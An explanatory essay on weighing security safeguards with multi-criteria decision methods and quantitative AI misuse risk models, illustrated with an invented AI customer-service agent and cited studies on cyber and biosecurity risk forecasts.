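Suppose a company's AI agent answers customers and can change their accounts. The company will buy one of three safeguards: staff approval of every change, an automatic monitor that blocks suspicious changes, or tight limits on what the agent may change, with staff making any other changes. The managers have three objectives, only one of which is measured in dollars. The figures in this example are invented.

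| Safeguard | Customers still harmed per year | Annual cost | Average wait added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approval | 20 | $200,000 | 30 minutes |
| Monitor | 50 | $120,000 | None |
| Tight limits | 80 | $40,000 | 12 minutes |

The managers first put each column on a value scale, where the worst figure scores 0 and the best scores 100. They treat every harmed customer as equally important, and every dollar likewise, so the monitor, which is halfway between the extremes on both columns, scores 50 on each. But they think the first 12 minutes of waiting annoy customers as much as the next 18, so a 12-minute wait scores 50 instead of the 60 it would score on a linear scale.

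They then set swing weights, which measure the importance of moving from the worst to the best figure on each objective. They imagine a safeguard with the worst figure in every column: 80 customers harmed, a cost of $200,000 and a 30-minute wait. If they could improve only one column to its best figure, they would cut harmed customers to 20, so that swing gets 100 points. They consider saving $160,000 to be 60 per cent as valuable and removing the wait 40 per cent, so those swings get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

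| Safeguard | Harm score | Cost score | Waiting score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approval | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Monitor | 50 | 50 | 100 | 60 |
| Tight limits | 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 |

The monitor leads by 10 points. A sensitivity check tests how much the weights or estimates must change before another option scores higher. If the managers raise the weight on harm and keep the other two weights in proportion, staff approval overtakes the monitor at a weight of 0.58. Tight limits win only if the weight on harm falls below 0.17. With the original weights, approval would win if the monitor left more than 62 customers harmed, instead of the estimated 50.

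The weights also imply a dollar value for each customer spared. Sparing 60 customers is worth 100 points and saving $160,000 is worth 60, so the managers value sparing one customer at about $4,400. If they raised that value above about $6,200, approval would become the best choice. A manager may have no idea whether 0.5 is the right weight but have a firm opinion on whether $4,400 is enough for a customer who loses access to an account for a week.

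### Why importance needs a range

Many teams skip the imagined worst case and ask only how important each objective is. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 frequent mistakes in such judgements. Keeney defines a value trade-off as how much an organisation must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. An importance weight without a range can't express this, because it leaves out how much each objective could change.

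If new quotes brought the costs closer together, to $130,000 for approval, $120,000 for the monitor and $110,000 for tight limits, the cost scores would still be 0, 50 and 100. Managers who had called cost "30 per cent important" would see no reason to change that figure, and the monitor would win again. But the swing in cost would now be $20,000 instead of $160,000, so it should get 7.5 points instead of 60.

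| Weights | Harm | Cost | Waiting | Approval | Monitor | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged "importance" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Adjusted to the new range | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 68 | 64 | 19 |

Approval should now rank first. Keeping the same weights would mean valuing harm to one customer at about $560, an eighth of the earlier figure, although nobody had decided to care less about customers.

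*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people stated importance directly. Their weights did not respond to the range of outcomes, although standard theory says they should. Swing weighting at least includes the range in the question people answer.

NIST's "High" label has the same defect when it describes the importance of a security outcome, because it leaves out how much a particular company could still gain.

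### When a new option changes the ranking

The best-known dispute in MCDA concerns Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Its users compare options in pairs, judging for example that B is three times as good as A on some criterion. They convert these comparisons into scores that sum to 1 for each criterion. They then multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results for each option.

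Because the shares must add up to 1, adding an option can change the order of the existing ones, which is called a rank reversal. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives an example with two equally weighted criteria.

| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, compared with B only | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| B, compared with A only | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
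| A, after C joins | 1/6 | 3/5 | 0.38 |
| B, after C joins | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.35 |
| C | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0.27 |

C is worse than B on the first criterion and no better on the second, so nobody should choose it. B is still three times as good as A on the first criterion, and A is still three times as good as B on the second. But A now beats B, because C received a third of the shares on the first criterion, where B is strong, and only a fifth on the second, where A is strong.

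Belton and Gear (1983) published the first such example in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. They added an exact copy of the winning option, B. Before the addition, B led A by 0.47 to 0.45, but afterward A led B by 0.37 to 0.29. A company using AHP in this form could prefer a monitor to staff approval, then switch to approval after discovering that a second supplier sells an identical monitor at the same price.

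Saaty defended some rank reversals as reasonable. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) retell the story of a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats. When the shop assistant finds another hat identical to her favourite, she buys her second choice to avoid meeting someone dressed like her. They also point out that AHP has an "ideal mode", in which users compare new options with the best of the original ones, so the existing order never changes. They wrote that all the software in common use offered this mode.

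Schoner accepts that a new option can carry information. A diner who learns that a restaurant serves frogs' legs may decide that the chef is skilled and order the salmon instead of the steak. But the diner would still order the salmon if the frogs' legs ran out, whereas an AHP reversal disappears when the extra option is removed. Schoner argues that if uniqueness matters, it should be a separate criterion. Saaty and colleagues object that such a criterion would make each option's score depend on all the others, which breaks the independence that most multi-criteria methods assume.

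A later defence, *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022), used simulated judgement errors to argue that AHP priorities are only estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. A lead of 0.47 to 0.45 is indeed too small to trust. But Schoner's reversal happens even when every judgement is perfect, and uncertainty does not justify adding a further error in a predictable direction.

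Schoner's argument is stronger for safeguards. A company that will buy only one monitor has no reason to rate it lower because a second supplier sells an identical one. If the company might buy both, it should compare packages of controls rather than downgrade the first monitor.

Swing weighting can fail in the same way if a team is careless. Suppose someone adds a fourth safeguard to the original example that matches staff approval on harm and waiting but costs $840,000. Nobody would buy it, but it widens the cost range, which raises approval's cost score from 0 to 80 and the monitor's from 50 to 90. With the old weights, approval now beats the monitor by 74 to 72. The managers can restore the right order by giving the larger cost swing 300 points instead of 60. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) recommends much the same remedy for AHP, which is to link how users scale the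 scores to how they weight the criteria.

### Interactions, and risk matrices built with MACBETH

Adding weighted scores also assumes that the value of doing well on one criterion doesn't depend on the others. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call the failure to find independent criteria a serious trap for an unwary analyst.

Suppose a team scores monitoring systems by averaging the share of an agent's actions that they log and the share of those logs that staff read. One system logs 90 per cent of actions, and staff read 10 per cent of the logs. Another logs half, and staff read half. Both score 50, but staff see 9 per cent of actions with the first system and 25 per cent with the second. The team could avoid this error by using one criterion, the share of actions that staff see. It should likewise score a monitor and the logs it needs as a single option.

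MACBETH, a method developed by Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick, lets people build value scales without stating any numbers. They judge the difference in attractiveness between two levels as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then flags contradictory judgements and finds a numerical scale that fits them all. Unlike a set of priority labels, this is an interval scale.

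In 2015 Lopes, Oliveira and Bana e Costa described using MACBETH to rebuild a risk matrix for the occupational safety unit of the Lisbon region's health authority. The unit's staff defined the possible health impacts, judged the differences between them and built a probability scale before colouring the matrix. The method for combining impacts also allowed for interactions between them. This approach corrects the arbitrary spacing of levels that made rankings change in the oil industry's matrices, but the resulting matrix still rates risks rather than controls.

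Saaty and colleagues correctly object that more than one MACBETH scale can fit the same judgements. If the gap from A to B is "weak" and the gap from B to C is "strong", the second gap could be twice or five times as large as the first. A team should therefore test whether its choice stays the same under other scales that fit.

### The case for simple ranks

All this questioning takes time that a small security team may not have. *Preference Programming* weighs the effort of asking people about their preferences against the loss from choosing a worse option. If a workshop uses $8,000 of staff time to choose between two safeguards whose benefits differ by $5,000, the company would have lost less by picking one at random.

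Ranks are a sensible compromise because people can often say which objective matters more without knowing by how much. Analysts can turn such a ranking into weights with a formula. For n objectives, the rank-order centroid weight of the objective in position k is

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n).

With three objectives, the weights are

- first: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61
- second: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.28
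- third: (1/3) / 3 = 0.11

These weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. In the original example, the managers ranked the swings in harm, cost and waiting in that order. The next table compares the managers' swing weights with rank-based and equal weights.

| Weighting method | Harm, cost, waiting | Approval | Monitor | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weights | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
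| Rank-order centroid | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 61 | 56 | 33 |
| Rank sum | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 50 | 58 | 42 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | 52 | 59 | 39 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33 | 67 | 50 |

Here the centroid formula leads to the wrong safeguard because it gives the top objective more weight than the managers did. It usually performs better than this. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), Barron and Barrett compared three rank-based formulas and found that all three were surprisingly effective at identifying the best option, and that the centroid was the most accurate. In 1994, Edwards and Barron reported that centroid weights led to the best option in 75 to 87 per cent of simulated decisions, depending on the set-up.

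The simulations may overstate how well the centroid performs, because it is the best guess when every set of weights that fits the ranking is equally likely, and real people's weights may not be distributed that way. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight methods against a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained from people, and the sum reciprocal method came closest on average. The older and simpler rank sum method was generally among the next best.

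In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant measures with equal weights often predicts an outcome better than experts do. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of a few measures, including grades and test scores, had a correlation of 0.48.

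Dawes's result is a good reason not to spend long deciding whether a weight should be 0.30 or 0.35. But his measures tended to rise together, since students with good grades often have good test scores. Weights matter most when objectives conflict, and safeguards that prevent more harm often cost more and slow people down. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people who make random errors when they judge weights. Both weights based on ratio judgements and weights based on ranks did clearly better than equal weights, and the ratio-based weights did better than the rank-based ones when the errors were small or moderate and equally well when the errors were large.

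None of these results shows that priority labels work, because ranking objectives is different from ranking controls. The simulations used every option's score on every objective and left out only the exact weights, whereas a reader of NIST's labels has no such scores. It would be a mistake to give the controls labelled High 61 per cent of a budget because the first centroid weight is 0.61.

A simple ranking of controls is still reasonable when the controls cost about the same, the team can easily reverse a bad decision, and the person doing the ranking knows the company's systems. A five-person firm might get most of the available benefit from an hour's discussion of what to fix first.

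### Estimating the harm directly

In the customer-service example, somebody still had to estimate that 20, 50 or 80 customers would come to harm. Quantitative risk models are one way to produce such figures. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, led one of the most detailed attempts for AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each model,

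expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

They divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. The attacker must complete every step, so the attack's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and a successful attack does $200,000 of harm. If the three steps succeed 50, 40 and 25 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose AI then raises the last step's success rate to 40 per cent, which raises the expected harm to $16 million. A control that reversed this change would prevent $6 million of harm, while a familiar control that halved the first step's success rate would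 prevent $8 million.

Murray and colleagues used scores on two tests of hacking skill to estimate the effect of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general method, includes a typical question for experts: if a certain task is the hardest coding task that a model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain type of malware? Nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. A computer drew random values from the resulting ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

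In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two, it appeared to lower the expected harm, partly because the estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the estimates without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the models can help to rank risks. But a defender who ranked risks by these results might neglect espionage because of a flaw in the method.

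### What the models say about safeguards

The nine models can't yet estimate how much most safeguards reduce risk, because they leave out improvements in defence and treat all of the AI's capabilities as available to attackers. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar factor. It multiplies the extra harm from AI by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model, with 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less for access restricted to trusted users. Suppose public access would add $100 million of harm a year. If the factor for trusted users were 0.3, restricting access would prevent $70 million of that harm, but if it were 0.9, only $10 million. Anterola and colleagues chose their figures for illustration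 and acknowledge that their evidence is weakest for this factor, which determines the safeguard's value. For biological risks, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

Developers can gather some of the missing evidence by testing, as in the "uplift model" described in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The developer estimates the risk without its AI assistant, then measures how much time people need to get past the safeguards. From that it estimates how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter, and how much risk the assistant would still add. Running the calculation with and without a safeguard would give an estimate of how much that safeguard reduces risk.

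Another approach is to ask forecasters about the safeguards directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These were the median answers.

| Situation | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
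| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, which would justify a very large budget. But a government that could afford only one measure would need a separate estimate for each, because this figure combines them.

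### False precision, disagreement and cost

A model with several uncertain inputs can be much less certain than any one of them. SaferAI's formula multiplies four inputs. Suppose each could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all four were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, but a typical combined error would still be about ninefold. With that much uncertainty, reporting the result as $16.2 million would be far too precise.

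Forecasters have made large errors about AI in both directions. Most of the experts in the epidemic study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters expected 27 per cent of novices with access to AI to complete three core laboratory tasks in a trial. Only 5 per cent did, a slightly lower rate than for novices without AI. Virologists made the least accurate predictions.

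The same forecasters disagreed widely about the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028. A quarter of them put it at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter at 1 per cent or more. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 2.5 expected deaths a year if the chance were 0.005 per cent, and 500 if it were 1 per cent.

This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who needs an answer, but priority labels would only have hidden it. When experts give numbers, they can see how far apart they are and look for the reason. The forecasters' estimates of the risk moved noticeably closer together after Parry and colleagues showed them the trial's results and one another's predictions.

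The expert time that quantitative risk models require limits how widely they can be used. SaferAI's human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each had to give 50 estimates, twice. The work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part. For the other eight scenarios they used a language model, prompted to answer as five different experts. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were close to the human experts', but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm than the model's did, in places more than ten times as large.

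There is also no agreed standard to copy. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that the field had no consensus on what the state of the art is. They point out that the methods used for nuclear plants assume engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system. Several of them work at SaferAI, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of modelling.

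Estimates also go out of date. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a model that updates its estimate of an AI system's risk as the system and its use change. The model's users would still have to define harm and decide how much risk to accept for their own field.

### Separate entries for each control

A publisher such as NIST could take a middle course between a single label and a full model by giving each control separate entries for its effect, its cost, the other controls it depends on, and the evidence behind the estimates. Wall argues that a manager needs the effect and the cost to choose well within a budget. The entries might look like this, with invented figures.

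| Control | Effect | Yearly cost | Needed first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that cuts off an AI agent | Prevents 50–80% of harm from agent errors | $50,000–$100,000 | Logs; separate credentials | Developers' tests only |
| Tested backups | Prevents 80–95% of harm from lost data | $20,000–$40,000 | None | Years of incident records |
| Staff training on fake voices | Prevents 10–50% of harm from voice fraud | $5,000–$15,000 | A second way to confirm payments | One small trial |

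The effects are shares of a harm, so each company can apply them to the harm it expects. A company that expects $400,000 of harm a year from agent errors would save $200,000 to $320,000 with the monitor and should probably buy it. One that expects $40,000 would save at most $32,000, which is less than the monitor's lowest price. A single priority label for the monitor would be wrong for at least one of these companies.

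The entry on evidence should describe the evidence, as in the table, because "High confidence" would be another ordinal label that people could misread. A description would also show where more investigation might be useful. For example, a company considering the training could run its own test calls before and after a pilot course, for much less than the price of training everyone.

None of the four options that NIST offered its community in April 2026 would have added estimates of the controls' effects or costs. NIST might reasonably object that it lacks the data, and that readers would give a government agency's guesses too much authority. Both objections also apply to a "High" label, which is itself a guess about a control's value and is harder to check than an estimate. Where nobody can give even a rough range, the publisher could write "unknown" and still list the control's prerequisites,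 which depend on how the control works and not on how often attacks happen.

Nobody appears to have tested whether entries like these lead to better spending. The closest evidence, from experiments by Sutherland and colleagues with more informative numbers on a risk matrix, is encouraging. But a busy manager might sort the table by effect and ignore the other columns, and four entries for each of 106 outcomes would be a lot to read. A spreadsheet could help by letting a company enter its budget and expected harms and then comparing whole plans, as in the knapsack problem. A short decision tree like SSVC would suit companies that can't estimate their expected harm.

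### Who could afford each method

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that not all of its risk mitigation methods will suit every developer or deployer, and the same is true of methods for choosing between them. A full risk model makes sense for a leading AI developer, a government or a large insurer. Spending ten thousand dollars and eight weeks on one is trivial compared with the stakes of deciding whether to release an AI model that might help criminals, but excessive for a restaurant that uses AI to forecast demand.

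Most medium-sized companies can do a multi-criteria analysis if they keep it small. With three to five objectives and a handful of options, it might take a few managers a day or two, plus the time to collect estimates. It is mainly worthwhile when objectives conflict and the purchase is large. Suppose an analysis costs $8,000 in staff time and has a one-in-five chance of changing the decision, with an average gain of $50,000 when it does. Its expected benefit is $10,000, slightly more than it costs. The same analysis would almost certainly not be worthwhile for a control that costs $5,000.

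A small firm could afford to rank its own objectives or its few most obvious weaknesses, and could use published entries if somebody else produced them. The publisher would bear most of the cost, and only once. If estimating the entries for one control cost $10,000 and 2,000 firms used them, that would be $5 per firm. No single small firm has a reason to pay for that, so the money would have to come from a government agency, a trade association or an insurer. An insurer has the advantage of seeing its customers' claims, which it could use to correct the entries.
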